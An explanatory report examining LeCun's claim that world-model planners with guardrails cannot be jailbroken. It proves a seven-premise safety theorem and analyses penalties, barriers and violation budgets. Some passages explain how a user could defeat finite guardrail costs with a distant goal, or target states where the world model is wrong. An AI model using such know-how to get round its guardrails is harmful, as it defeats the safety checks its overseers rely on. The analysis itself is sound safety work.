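# Can a planner with an exact world model make constraint violations impossible?

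## The claim and the terms it uses

Some AI systems plan their actions by predicting the results of several courses of action and carrying out one whose predicted results meet conditions their designers wrote down. Control engineers have long steered machines and chemical plants this way. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and now chairs the start-up Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, argues that general-purpose AI should work this way, and safety is one of his main reasons. He holds that a planning system with the right guardrails cannot get past them, which is a stronger promise than chatbot developers usually make.

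### Planning with a world model

Suppose a robot has to carry plates from a dinner table to a sink four squares straight ahead across a tiled kitchen floor. A toddler's play mat covers the second square, and the robot must keep off it.

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment: here, which square the robot stands on. An *action* is something the robot can do in one time step, such as moving one square forward, left or right. A *world model* is a function that predicts the next state of the world from the current state and an action. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation between LeCun and a Google executive, use the same definition: state, action, next state. In symbols,

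ŝₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ),

where f is the world model and the hat marks a prediction.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions for the next several time steps, and its *horizon*, H, is the number of steps it covers. To predict where a plan leads, the system gives the world model the current state and the first action, then feeds the predicted state back in with the second action, and repeats this until the plan ends. A *cost* is a number that is higher for worse outcomes. In the kitchen, the task cost could be the number of squares between the robot and the sink when the plan ends. A *constraint* is a condition that every state or action along the plan must meet, here "not on the mat". A plan is *feasible* if it satisfies every constraint according to the world model. The *planner* is the procedure that searches through candidate plans, using the world model to predict the outcome of each.

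Suppose the horizon is four moves. Moving forward four times ends at the sink, with a task cost of zero, but the planner rejects this plan because the second predicted state is on the mat. The best remaining plan is to step left and go forward three times, which leaves the robot two squares short. With a horizon of six, the planner finds the whole detour: left, forward four times, right. A robot that looks only four moves ahead can still reach the sink if it replans from each new square, as controllers of this type usually do.

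The designer could also have penalised driving onto the mat instead of forbidding it. Suppose driving onto it adds 1 to the quantity the planner is minimising. At a horizon of four, the total is then 1 for the straight route and 2 for the sidestep, so the planner sends the robot over the mat. A term that adds a penalty for unsafe predicted states to this quantity is called a *guardrail cost*. A *hard constraint* is a rule that no gain on the task can outweigh.

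In both versions, the planner checks whether the predicted squares satisfy the mat rule. If a wheel slips, or someone has moved the mat since the robot last looked, the robot can break the rule even though the predictions satisfied it.

### LeCun's architecture

LeCun set out his design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a paper he posted online in 2022. The paper divides an agent into modules, of which the cost module matters most for safety. One part of this module, the intrinsic cost, measures how bad the agent's present state is, and is hard-wired so that training cannot alter it. The other part, the critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost. LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost fixed so that an agent that keeps learning would not drift into bad behaviour.

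His later talks keep the idea of costs that steer the agent while it runs, and rename the pieces. The fullest spoken version is a talk at ETH Zurich, LeCun's *World Models* (2026), in a video dated 1 June 2026. The system he describes there works as follows:

1. A perception module turns what the system observes into a representation of the current state. Observation covers only what is in view, so a memory supplies the rest.
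2. The system proposes a sequence of actions and passes it, with the current state, to the world model, which predicts the outcome.
3. A task objective scores that outcome. It gives zero if the system has accomplished the task and a positive number otherwise, perhaps a measure of how far there is to go.
4. A further set of objectives, the guardrails, scores the predicted states along the way for harm to people and other bad effects.
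5. An optimiser changes the proposed actions and repeats the prediction, looking for the sequence with the lowest total.

Written as a formula, the planner looks for the actions a₀, …, a_H₋₁ that minimise

T(ŝ_H) + Σₜ Σᵢ Gᵢ(ŝₜ),

where T is the task cost of the final predicted state and each Gᵢ is one guardrail cost, applied to every predicted state from step 1 to step H. The diagrams in an earlier lecture under the same title, LeCun's *World Models* (2026), which he gave at Brown University on 1 April, have the same layout, with guardrail costs along the chain of predictions and the task cost at its end.

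The search happens at inference, the stage when a finished system produces an output. In most machine learning, a cost function shapes the network during training and is not used afterwards. LeCun stresses that his system uses its objectives at inference. He also says that little of this is new. Planning by optimisation over a world model is close to model predictive control, a standard method in control engineering that he traces to the 1960s.

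Engineers often derive the equations of a plant from physics, but LeCun wants to learn the world model from video and other sensor data, using a type of network he calls JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture). A JEPA learns an abstract representation that leaves out whatever it cannot predict, and it makes its predictions in that representation instead of predicting every pixel of the next video frame. There is a good reason to leave out such detail, since nobody could predict the faces in a lecture hall from a view of one corner. However, a guardrail that uses the predicted representations can react only to what they have kept.

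Parts of the design do not exist yet, so the safety claim, as it applies to a general-purpose assistant, is about a machine that nobody has built. For long tasks LeCun wants hierarchical planning, in which a coarse plan sets subgoals for finer ones. His example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The top-level plan has two steps, getting to the airport and catching a plane, and the levels below work out how to reach the street and find a taxi. The Brown slides put guardrails at each level of this hierarchy, but at ETH Zurich he called hierarchical planning an unsolved problem and recommended it as a topic to anyone starting a doctorate.

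### From "steerable and safe" to "you can't jailbreak"

The fixed cost in the 2022 paper was meant to protect against drift. By 2023 LeCun was presenting the whole design as a route to safe AI. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, reproduced the closing slides of his MIT lecture on what he now called objective-driven AI, and reported his claim that the proposal would make AI "safe and steerable". LeCun repeated the claim the next year in the subtitle of *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), his slides for a lecture to Harvard's mathematics department on 28 March, which promised systems that learn, remember, reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe".

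The earlier description, steerable and safe, could also apply to a good car. The later wording goes further by specifying how the safety comes about. In a Paris talk, partly transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he asked for systems that are "controllable and safe by design not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is the extra training that developers give a language model to shape its behaviour. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, which covers another session, reports that he called future systems with built-in guardrails safe by construction and compared the level of risk with that of aeroplanes.

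Shwartz-Ziv and Roush (2025) also drew the contrast with fine-tuning when they interviewed LeCun for the 15 December 2025 episode of *The Information Bottleneck*, titling one section "AI safety by construction, not fine-tuning". The Brown slides of April 2026 list "controllable and safe" among the properties of the systems AMI Labs wants to build. They define an objective-driven architecture as one that searches for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". Two months later, at ETH Zurich, LeCun said that such a system "can be made intrinsically safe", that "you can't jailbreak a system like this", and that it can only optimise its guardrail and task objectives.

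These statements do not all describe the same mathematics. In optimisation, "subject to" introduces a hard constraint, and the planner discards any plan that breaks it. A guardrail cost is one term in a sum, so a large enough gain in other terms can outweigh it, as happened with the mat. The Brown slides use both expressions, and also say that guardrail objectives "implement safety constraints", as if the two were interchangeable. In the ETH Zurich talk, a single phrase describes the system as both obeying the guardrail objective and optimising it. The charitable reading is that LeCun means hard constraints and draws them as costs because costs suit optimisers. The claim "You can't jailbreak a system like this" makes sense only if he means hard constraints.

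He comes close a few times to saying what the claim depends on. At ETH Zurich he said the approach needs "some world model", but he didn't say how good the model must be. In the Brown slides, he advises researchers to use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) only when planning does not yield the predicted outcome, and then to use it to adjust the world model or the critic. He is therefore assuming that predictions will sometimes be wrong. He goes furthest in his conversation with Manyika, where he says nobody can predict everything that happens in the physical world, because sensors are noisy and measure only part of it. He adds that a wrong prediction means the model is wrong, and that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are.

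A planner with that last ability could reject plans with uncertain outcomes, which would make it safer. But LeCun mentions the ability to explain curiosity, and he wants the system to take the uncertain action, observe the result and correct its model. He doesn't connect these remarks to the guardrails in either the slides or the conversation.

### A trained tendency and a check made while planning

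LeCun contrasts his approach throughout with large language models (LLMs), the type of system behind today's chatbots. By May 2026, he was describing LLMs as intrinsically unsafe, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*. His argument is about which part of a system makes it safe.

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers to compute each token. To make it refuse dangerous requests, developers train it further on examples of good and bad answers, which makes refusals likely and harmful answers rare. Harmful answers remain possible because the last step of the computation normally gives every token in the vocabulary some probability above zero. If the chance of a harmful answer is one in a million per request, the chance of at least one harmful answer over a million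 independent requests is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent.

Real requests are more likely to cause violations than independent draws, because some users deliberately look for wording that gets around the constraints, which is known as jailbreaking. LeCun told his Zurich audience that there is always a way to break the conditioning. The reason he gave Manyika is that developers fine-tune for common questions, but there are endless unusual ones.

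A planner with a hard constraint tests every plan it considers against that constraint and rejects any plan that violates it, however the task is phrased. A clever request can change the task cost, and so which plans look attractive, but it can't affect the test unless it can also alter the constraint or the system's representation of the world. LeCun is right that rejecting unsafe plans is different in kind from making them unlikely.

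This difference doesn't cleanly separate language models from world models, though, because developers can also add a check at the moment of use to a language model. In constrained generation, a program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero before the model picks the next one, so the output is certain to have, say, the format that another program expects. This makes format violations impossible, but the text may still be false or dangerous because the check excludes only what it tests for. LeCun's proposal is more ambitious because its check tests predicted consequences, and people care about consequences.

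LeCun's design also depends on training, and he calls the training of the world model "the big question". Training directly shapes a language model's choice of output, while in his planner it shapes the prediction that the constraint then tests. If the world model has wrongly learned that an action is harmless, the planner can run its check correctly and still approve the action.

At ETH Zurich, LeCun moves between two claims within a few sentences. The first, about the computation, is that every output the system produces has to obey the guardrail objective. The second, about the world, is that the states the system brings about will not kill or hurt anyone. A designer can secure the first by writing the planner correctly, but the second requires further premises, most obviously that the world model is accurate. When LeCun says that "you can't jailbreak a system like this", does he mean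 that a violation is impossible, and if so, under what assumptions?

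## The guarantee stated and proved

Seven assumptions together make a violation impossible, and the proof is short. Control engineers routinely prove theorems of this form, so the result is not controversial, and most of the interest is in the assumptions.

### The theorem

As before, f is the world model and aₜ is the action at step t. Let sₜ be the real state at step t, and ŝₜ the system's estimate of that state. Let r be the real dynamics, so that sₜ₊₁ = r(sₜ, aₜ). (If the world were truly random, r would have to return a set of possible next states.) Let C be the set of states that the written constraint allows, and S the set of states free of the harm the designers wanted to prevent. In the kitchen, C might be "every square except the second" and S "every square that the play mat does not cover". Once someone moves the mat, C and S are no longer the same.

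At each step the system plans from ŝₜ, carries out the first action of the plan, and then plans again. Grüne (2013), in *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, gives this loop as the basic form of the engineering method that LeCun says his design resembles. The seven premises are:

1. *Exact dynamics.* f(s, a) = r(s, a) for every state and action the planner may consider.
2. *Known starting state.* ŝ₀ = s₀, and whenever the system later replaces its predicted state with a reading from its sensors, the reading is right.
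3. *Correct constraint.* Every state in C is also in S.
4. *Hard enforcement.* The planning problem includes C as a hard constraint, so a plan counts as feasible only if every state predicted along it lies in C.
5. *Sound planner.* The planner never outputs a plan that is not feasible.
6. *A feasible plan at every replanning step.* Whenever the system has to plan, at least one feasible plan exists.
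7. *Faithful execution.* The action the system carries out is the first action of the plan that the planner output.

**Theorem.** If premises 1 to 7 hold, then sₜ ∈ S for every t ≥ 1 for as long as the system runs.

A system that meets all seven conditions never brings about a state its designers wanted to prevent. The theorem excludes the starting state because no plan can change it.

Premises 4 and 5 are easy to confuse. Premise 4 is about the problem the designers pose, and premise 5 is about the program that solves it. The kitchen robot with the penalty broke premise 4. Even if avoiding the mat were a hard constraint, a solver that stops early could still output a plan that crosses it, which would break premise 5.

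Engineers openly acknowledge the first two premises. "Nominal" in Grüne's title means that the gap between model and plant is assumed to be small enough to neglect. He also lists as a disadvantage of the method that the controller needs the full state, which an estimator usually has to reconstruct from measurements.

### The proof

The proof uses induction over time steps to show that the system's estimated state always equals its true state (ŝₜ = sₜ). It shows that they are equal at the start, and that if they are equal at any step, they are equal at the next.

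At step 0 the claim is premise 2. Now suppose it is true at step t.

- A feasible plan exists (premise 6), so the planner has something to output, and what it outputs is feasible (premise 5). The first predicted state is therefore allowed: f(ŝₜ, aₜ) ∈ C (premise 4).
- The system carries out aₜ and nothing else (premise 7), so the real next state is sₜ₊₁ = r(sₜ, aₜ).
- The model is exact (premise 1) and the system knows where it is (the supposition), so r(sₜ, aₜ) = f(sₜ, aₜ) = f(ŝₜ, aₜ). The real next state is the predicted one, and it lies in C.
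- Everything in C is in S (premise 3), so sₜ₊₁ ∈ S.

The system then either takes its prediction as its new believed state or reads the state correctly from its sensors. In both cases ŝₜ₊₁ = sₜ₊₁, which is the claim at step t + 1. The same argument applies at every later step, which completes the proof.

The same reasoning applies if the system carries out several moves before replanning, because the later states in a feasible plan are also in C. If the system replans after every move, the proof uses only the first predicted state of each plan. Planning further ahead matters for premise 6 because it helps the system avoid states from which every action violates the constraint.

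Published proofs follow this pattern. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent learns by trial and error from images while a monitor restricts its actions. The paper's safety theorem requires a correct model (premise 1) and a correct translation of each image into symbols (premise 2), and the proof is by induction on the length of the run.

The step that swaps r for f is the most likely to fail in practice. Sambharya, Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Verifying performance, stability, and feasibility of inexact non-linear model predictive controllers*, study a common controller that replaces curved dynamics with a straight-line approximation around the current state. Its predicted next state satisfies the constraint by construction. The real next state differs by the approximation error and may fall outside the allowed set, so they run a separate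 worst-case search to see whether it ever does. By contrast, the controller checks limits on the action itself, such as a motor's top speed, without a prediction, so model error cannot affect that check.

### A corridor with a pit

A corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5, and cell 0 is a pit. A robot in cell 2 has to plan three moves, each one cell left (L) or right (R), so there are 2³ = 8 possible plans. LLL and LLR both reach the pit on the second move, so the planner rejects them. The other six keep the robot at cell 1 or above, and the planner may output any of them.

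Suppose the robot is looking for a parcel that has fallen into the pit, and the task cost is the number of the cell where the robot ends up. The two rejected plans would have scored 0, the best possible score. Of the remaining plans, LRL and RLL score 1, three others score 3, and RRR scores 5. A good optimiser picks LRL or RLL and a poor one might pick RRR, but the robot stays out of the pit either way. The task cost does not appear in any of the seven premises. Safety comes from rejecting infeasible plans, and the optimiser only chooses among the rest.

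The guarantee does not require an optimal plan. If it did, it would apply to few working controllers. Sambharya and colleagues point out that when the dynamics are non-linear, finding a global optimum usually takes too much computation for real-time use, so working controllers use suboptimal plans.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes repair and delivery steps for a rover at an uncrewed lunar base, and a separate program controls which of them the rover carries out. The rover cannot undo two of its operations: pulling a module out of a unit that is under power, and handing over cargo, which then locks into place. The program allows these only when measurements have confirmed every precondition. Huang and colleagues prove by induction that, if the measurements are sound, no irreversible action goes ahead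 on a false precondition, whatever the language model proposes. In this report's terms, the model and the program together make up the planner, and the program makes it sound.

They also ran the whole system in a physics simulation. The language model proposed an irreversible action with an unconfirmed precondition 19 times during ordinary work, and the experimenters added four more such proposals. The program withheld all 23. Under a laxer rule that allowed any action not known to be wrong, the rover carried out all 21 such proposals, 8 of which had a false precondition.

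Skill at planning does not make up for a missing constraint. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on household and workplace tasks that contained dangers, such as putting a knife down near a child. The instructions did not state rules against these, so the models had to infer the dangers from the description. The best planner failed to produce a working plan on only 0.4 per cent of tasks, but its plan was dangerous 28.3 per cent of the time.

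Premise 6 can still depend on optimality. According to Sambharya and colleagues, many guarantees for non-linear controllers assume that the planner finds the global optimum every time, including some guarantees that a feasible plan will continue to exist. Designers can sometimes avoid this assumption. The controller in *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) ensures that a feasible plan continues to exist even when its plans are suboptimal, provided that some choice of action can always keep the system inside the allowed set despite disturbances.

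### Breaking the premises one at a time

Suppose that cell 1 of the corridor is icy, so that a robot stepping left into it slides on into the pit, and that the world model omits the ice. Premise 1 is then false and the other six are true. Suppose instead that the floor is dry and the model is perfect, but the robot is in cell 1 when it believes it is in cell 2. Premise 2 is then false. The table traces each plan until the plan ends or the robot reaches the pit.

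| Plan | Predicted cells | Planner's decision | Real cells, icy floor | Real cells, start in cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLL | 1, 0 | rejects | | |
| LLR | 1, 0 | rejects | | |
| LRL | 1, 2, 1 | approves | 0 (pit) | 0 (pit) |
| LRR | 1, 2, 3 | approves | 0 (pit) | 0 (pit) |
| RLL | 3, 2, 1 | approves | 3, 2, 0 (pit) | 2, 1, 0 (pit) |
| RLR | 3, 2, 3 | approves | 3, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 2 |
| RRL | 3, 4, 3 | approves | 3, 4, 3 | 2, 3, 2 |
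| RRR | 3, 4, 5 | approves | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 |

Either mistake causes a fall in the same three of the six approved plans, including both optimal plans for the parcel task. The planner worked correctly every time, and replanning after each move would not help a robot that falls on its first move.

The remaining premises break just as easily:

- Premise 3: cell 5 contains an open stairwell that nobody wrote into the constraint, and the planner approves RRR.
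- Premise 4: entering the pit merely adds 0.5 to the cost. LLL then totals 0.5, against 1 for the best plan that stays out.
- Premise 5: the planner runs out of time and outputs LLR, which it happened to be examining.
- Premise 6: a gate locks behind any robot that enters cell 1, the robot has to keep moving, and the planner looks only one move ahead. It approves the step left, correctly, and then has no feasible plan.
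- Premise 7: a technician has swapped the motor leads, so the approved plan RRR comes out as LLL.

None of the seven premises is redundant, because each of these examples leaves the other six intact until the failure. The number seven depends partly on how failures are classified. One engineer might classify a slipping wheel as wrong dynamics and another as unfaithful execution, but the theorem is the same either way as long as one of the premises covers it.

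### "Cannot" and "does not"

So is a violation impossible? There are two ways of putting the result that sound alike:

- Necessarily, if the premises hold, no violation occurs.
- If the premises hold, then a violation is necessarily absent.

The proof establishes that necessarily, if all seven premises hold, no violation occurs. Logicians write this as □(P → N), where □ means "necessarily", P is the seven premises together, and N is "no violation occurs". The proof doesn't establish the much stronger claim that if the premises hold, then necessarily no violation occurs, which is written P → □N.

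Inferring the second from the first is called the modal fallacy. Swartz (1993), in *'The' Modal Fallacy*, illustrates it with his brother Paul. If Paul has one daughter and two sons, then he has to have at least one son. Paul does have one daughter and two sons, but it doesn't follow that he has to have at least one son, because he might have had no children at all. His having a son is necessary only given the description of his family, and Swartz argues that we can't drop the description and still call it necessary.

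The corridor robot is in Paul's position. If the floor is dry, the robot starts from cell 2 and the other premises hold, it does not fall. It still could have fallen, because the floor could have been icy. Deriving the unconditional □N would also require □P, which says that the premises could not have been false. Some of the seven premises come closer to this than others. Hard enforcement and the planner's soundness are properties of a program, so a mathematician may be able to prove them. No proof can establish that a floor is dry, that a sensor is reading correctly or that nobody has touched the wiring.

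It would be pedantic to raise this objection whenever an engineer says "can't". When a lift mechanic says that the lift can't move with its doors open, everyone understands that the interlock has to be working. It is fair to assume a similar condition when LeCun says that nobody can jailbreak such a system. On one reading he is right, because the theorem's premises don't involve the task cost, so the theorem holds whatever task a user sets.

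However, the request influences which states the system visits. A world model that is exact in the kitchen may be wrong about the garage, and a user who knows this can ask for something from the garage. This is why Premise 1 covers every state and action the planner may consider. Someone told only that the system "can't" violate its constraints would not know that an attacker would look for states where the model is wrong.

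### How the chances of failure add up

Swartz finds the same mistake in reasoning about probability. In his example, 98 per cent of pneumonia patients recover, but the figure for those over eighty is 23 per cent. We can't conclude that Josephine has a 98 per cent chance of recovery just because she has pneumonia, since she may also be over eighty. A probability depends on the information it is based on, just as a relative necessity does. The chance of a violation is zero given the seven premises, but an operator wants to know the chance given that the premises are merely likely.

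The theorem gives a ceiling on that chance. If a violation occurs, at least one premise must have failed, since otherwise the theorem would be false. And the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With pᵢ for the chance that premise i fails at some point during a mission,

P(violation) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₇.

If seven premises each fail with probability 0.001, the probability that at least one fails is at most 0.007, by the *union bound*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) states the general rule that the uncertainty of a deductively valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

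The bound holds even if the failures are not independent, which matters because failures in real systems often have a common cause. The chance that at least one of the seven premises fails is 1 − 0.999⁷, about 0.698 per cent, if they fail independently, and 0.1 per cent if they only ever fail together. The chance of a violation reaches the full 0.7 per cent only if no two failures coincide and every failure leads to a violation. When the premises are consistent and none is redundant, some assignment of probabilities reaches the bound, so nobody can tighten it without knowing more about the system.

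The real figure will usually be lower, because a premise can fail without causing harm, as it did for the robots that walked away from the ice. A published result illustrates this for premise 2. Suppose a system is 90 per cent sure that it is in cell 2, thinks it might be in cell 1, and checks its plan only for cell 2. By a theorem in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026), the probability that it acts unsafely is one minus its belief in the most likely state, so 10 per cent here. The theorem counts an action as unsafe if the planner did not verify its preconditions. Whether the robot then falls depends on the plan, since LRL from cell 1 ends in the pit and RRR does not. A planner that checked both cells would approve only RLR, RRL and RRR, which are safe from either cell.

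The 0.7 per cent is less reassuring if 0.001 is the chance of failure per planning step instead of per mission. Over a thousand steps, the sum then comes to 7, which is useless as an upper bound because a probability can't exceed 1. To get back to 0.7 per cent over those thousand steps, every premise would need a failure rate of one in a million per step. A planner whose premises can fail therefore has a risk that accumulates with use, as a chatbot does. The useful comparison is between the sizes of the two risks, and the planner's is not necessarily smaller.

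The other problem is that some of these probabilities are not frequencies. An engineer can count how often a sensor misreads, but the written constraint either has a gap or doesn't, so p₃ can only express how likely the designers think a gap is. If they put it at 10 per cent, the bound is 10.6 per cent, and perfecting the other six premises would lower it only to 10 per cent.

### Is the theorem a tautology?

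The theorem assumes that the model, the sensors and the constraint are all correct and that the machinery works, and it concludes that nothing goes wrong. Described this way, it would be true of any machine, so a reader may suspect that it amounts to very little.

This is partly true. The premises of every valid argument in some sense already contain its conclusion, and here the conclusion follows unusually directly. The proof is not evidence that any actual system is safe.

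Still, the list is informative because it does not require the planner to be clever, well trained or well disposed, or the user to be honest. "Nothing goes wrong if nothing goes wrong" would have to include all of those conditions. The list is also complete, in that any violation must involve the failure of at least one of the seven premises. An investigator therefore knows where to look, and a designer can give each premise to a different team. Training a chatbot to refuse does not produce a list like this. When such a chatbot gives a harmful answer, often no particular part has failed to do what its makers specified.

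Huang and colleagues make this reply about their rover. They say their proof reduces the job of assurance from verifying a neural network to qualifying sensors and the thresholds for accepting evidence. In 21,000 simulated trials with sound observations, the rover took no hazardous action, even when the proposals were deliberately faulty or every entry in the inventory was false. Since the theorem rules out hazardous actions under these conditions, those trials test whether the program matches the proof. In more informative trials, they deliberately broke the premise by flipping sensor readings at random. There were no hazardous actions in 5,000 trials with error rates up to 2 per cent, 2 in 1,000 trials at 5 per cent and 4 in 1,000 at 10 per cent. The error rate they had measured on the simulated rover itself was 0.72 per cent. Hazards were much rarer than errors because a wrong reading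 does harm only if it happens to settle a precondition of an irreversible action.

For that rover, this is a good answer to the charge of tautology. The rover's designers learned from the theorem which quantity to measure, and they found a margin when they measured it. But the rover's world consists of about 360 true-or-false facts about equipment and cargo, and its "hazardous actions" are two operations that someone identified beforehand.

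Learned world models for open settings are harder to divide up. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort failures into six stages: observations, state and memory, dynamics, evaluation and planning, action, and feedback and update. The first five correspond fairly well to the premises, although the first two both fall under premise 2 and most of premises 3 to 6 fall under evaluation and planning. In their example, a robot loses track of an obstacle hidden from view, its model predicts a clear path, the planner accepts it, and a delay in execution leaves too little time to stop. An investigator can find the first mistake in that chain, but testing the stages separately might not have revealed how their failures would combine.

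The sixth stage has no counterpart among the premises, because the theorem treats f as fixed. Whenever a system of LeCun's kind corrects its world model, f changes, and someone has to establish premise 1 again for the new model. The value of the reply therefore depends on whether anyone can check each premise and keep checking it. An engineer can do this for the rover. For a general-purpose assistant, premise 1 covers every state and action its planner may consider, and it is much less clear how anyone would test that.

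## Penalties, hard limits and the search for a plan

Premises 4 and 5 require a hard constraint and a sound planner, and good code should be enough to secure both. But LeCun represents his guardrails as costs, and the planners he and his colleagues have built search for low-cost plans by random sampling. When does a cost act as a hard constraint, and does this kind of search output only feasible plans?

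### How heavy a penalty has to be

A robot on a straight track has to stop as close as it can to the 2-metre mark, but it must not pass the 1-metre mark because stairs begin just after it. If x is the stopping position in metres, the planner has to minimise (x − 2)² subject to x ≤ 1, and the solution is x = 1.

Suppose the designer replaces the constraint with a penalty that grows with the square of the overshoot. The planner now minimises

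(x − 2)² + ρ · max(0, x − 1)²,

where ρ is the weight of the penalty. Past the mark, the slope of this total is 2(x − 2) + 2ρ(x − 1). Setting the slope to zero gives

x = 1 + 1/(1 + ρ).

With a penalty weight of 9, the robot stops 10 centimetres past the mark, and with a weight of 99 it stops 1 centimetre past. No finite weight brings the overshoot to zero. At the mark, the task cost is still falling at a rate of 2 per metre, while the squared penalty has zero slope there, so a small enough overshoot always reduces the task cost by more than it adds in penalty.

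By contrast, a penalty proportional to the overshoot can stop the robot exactly at the limit if its weight is large enough. The total to minimise is then (x − 2)² + ρ · max(0, x − 1), which has slope 2(x − 2) + ρ past the mark. With a weight of 1, the robot still runs on to 1.5 metres. With a weight of 2 or more, it stops at exactly 1 metre. This threshold of 2 is the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the lowest achievable value of (x − 2)² would fall if the designer relaxed the limit. At or above that weight, any overshoot adds more to the penalty than it takes off (x − 2)².

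Mathematicians call a penalty *exact* if some finite weight gives the same answer as the hard constraint. Convex problems have a bowl-shaped cost and an allowed region without dents or holes. For these problems, a linear penalty is exact under mild conditions, and any weight above the Lagrange multiplier is large enough.

The multiplier depends on the task as well as the constraint, so a penalty that works for one task can fail on another. Suppose the designer chooses a linear penalty with ρ = 2, tests it on the 2-metre task and ships the robot. A user then asks it to get as close as possible to the 5-metre mark. The multiplier for this task is 8, so a weight of 2 is too small, and the robot stops at 4 metres, well down the stairs. A more urgent task also raises the multiplier. If the target stays at 2 metres but the task cost counts ten times as much, the multiplier is 20 and the robot stops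 at 1.9 metres.

This matters for LeCun's claim about jailbreaking. A user who can change only the task cannot make the planner violate a hard constraint, but if violations carry only a finite penalty, the task helps determine whether the best plan includes one. A distant goal is enough to make the planner choose a violation, even without a cunning prompt.

The designer can fix this fairly easily by limiting the task cost so that it never changes by more than L per metre, whatever the request. A linear penalty with ρ > L then works for every task, because moving back to the mark from any position beyond it reduces the penalty by more than it can raise the task cost. The kitchen robot could use a fixed penalty instead. Four moves change its distance from the sink by at most four squares in either direction, so a penalty above 8 for touching the mat outweighs any possible gain, wherever the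 sink is. LeCun could therefore keep finite guardrail costs and still get hard constraints, provided that he bounded the task cost and that a feasible plan existed. He mentions no such bound in the Brown slides.

If no feasible plan exists, a planner with penalties returns the least bad plan it can find, while a planner with a hard constraint returns nothing. Engineers sometimes replace a hard constraint with a penalty so that the controller always returns a plan, but they give up the guarantee that the plan will satisfy the constraint.

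### Barriers, infinite costs and adjustable weights

A *barrier function* raises the cost before the robot reaches the limit. For the robot on the track, the planner could minimise

(x − 2)² − μ ln(1 − x).

The logarithm term grows without bound as x approaches 1 from below and is undefined at 1 and beyond. The robot stops at about 0.63 metres with μ = 1, at 0.95 with μ = 0.1 and at 0.995 with μ = 0.01, so it now errs by stopping short of the limit. But the search has to start from an allowed position, and because it moves in finite steps, the program has to make sure that no step jumps over the barrier.

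The designer could also make the guardrail cost zero in every allowed state and infinite everywhere else. Minimising the task cost plus this guardrail cost is the same as minimising the task cost subject to a hard constraint, which supports the charitable reading of LeCun.

This cost is awkward to optimise, though. LeCun says in the Brown slides that world models should preferably be differentiable, which would let an optimiser follow the slope of the cost towards better actions. A cost that is flat and then infinite has no useful slope. Programmers are therefore tempted to use a large finite number, which brings back the problem of the multiplier. Using a true infinity can also cause trouble, because if every candidate plan costs infinity, many standard routines for picking the smallest item in a list return the first one, and an infeasible plan can be mistaken for a solution.

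A designer who doesn't know the multiplier can have the program find it with the *augmented Lagrangian* method. This method minimises the objective plus a linear and a squared penalty, then raises the linear weight λ in proportion to the remaining overshoot. On the track, the program could minimise (x − 2)² + λ(x − 1) + (x − 1)², starting with λ = 0. The first round puts the robot at 1.5 metres. Adding twice the overshoot raises λ to 1, and the second round gives 1.25 metres. The third gives 1.125. The overshoot halves each round, and λ approaches 2, the correct multiplier. But every round still puts the robot past the mark, so a program that runs out of time after three rounds leaves it 12.5 centimetres too far.

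### A budget for violations

Researchers who train agents by trial and error often state safety limits as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It earns rewards, and it incurs a cost C whenever it does something unsafe. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward subject to

E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d,

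where E is the average over many runs, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1 that shrinks later costs, and d is the budget.

The limit applies to an average, so individual runs can exceed it. Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 for every second it spends in a walkway reserved for people, ignoring discounting for now. It makes 10 deliveries a shift if it stays out of the walkway, and 20 if it cuts across, which puts it in the walkway for 20 seconds. With a budget of 2 seconds per shift, the robot can cut across on one shift in ten, chosen at random. It then averages 11 deliveries and exactly 2 seconds in the walkway, which satisfies the constraint and beats staying out altogether. An optimiser will use its budget whenever doing so increases its reward. The constraint also doesn't limit how the violations are spread, so 200 seconds on one shift in a hundred would be equally acceptable.

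Discounting weakens the limit further. If γ is 0.99, a violation at step 500 counts for less than 0.7 per cent of one at the start, so about 150 violations at step 500 count as much as one at the start.

If the budget d is zero, the expected-cost constraint becomes a hard one, at least under the model that predicts the costs. Costs can't be negative, so their average is zero only if the chance of any violation is zero.

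A budget of zero can be too strict when the cost function is learned. In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave a world-model agent a safety budget of 2.0 for tasks it had to perform from camera images. The agent learns its cost function along with its world model, and a learned function rarely outputs exactly zero, even in a completely safe state. With a budget of zero, the planner might reject every plan. On simpler tasks, they calculated the cost from reconstructed sensor readings and could set the budget to zero. A guardrail in LeCun's design that has to recognise harm in images will have the same difficulty, however the optimiser uses it.

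The limit of 2.0 is stricter than it sounds because SafeDreamer's planner adds up the predicted cost over a 15-step plan and scales the sum to the length of an episode. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a plan passes only if its predicted cost before scaling is below 0.03. A plan with one certain collision has a scaled cost of about 67 and fails. The budget mainly allows for noise in the cost function.

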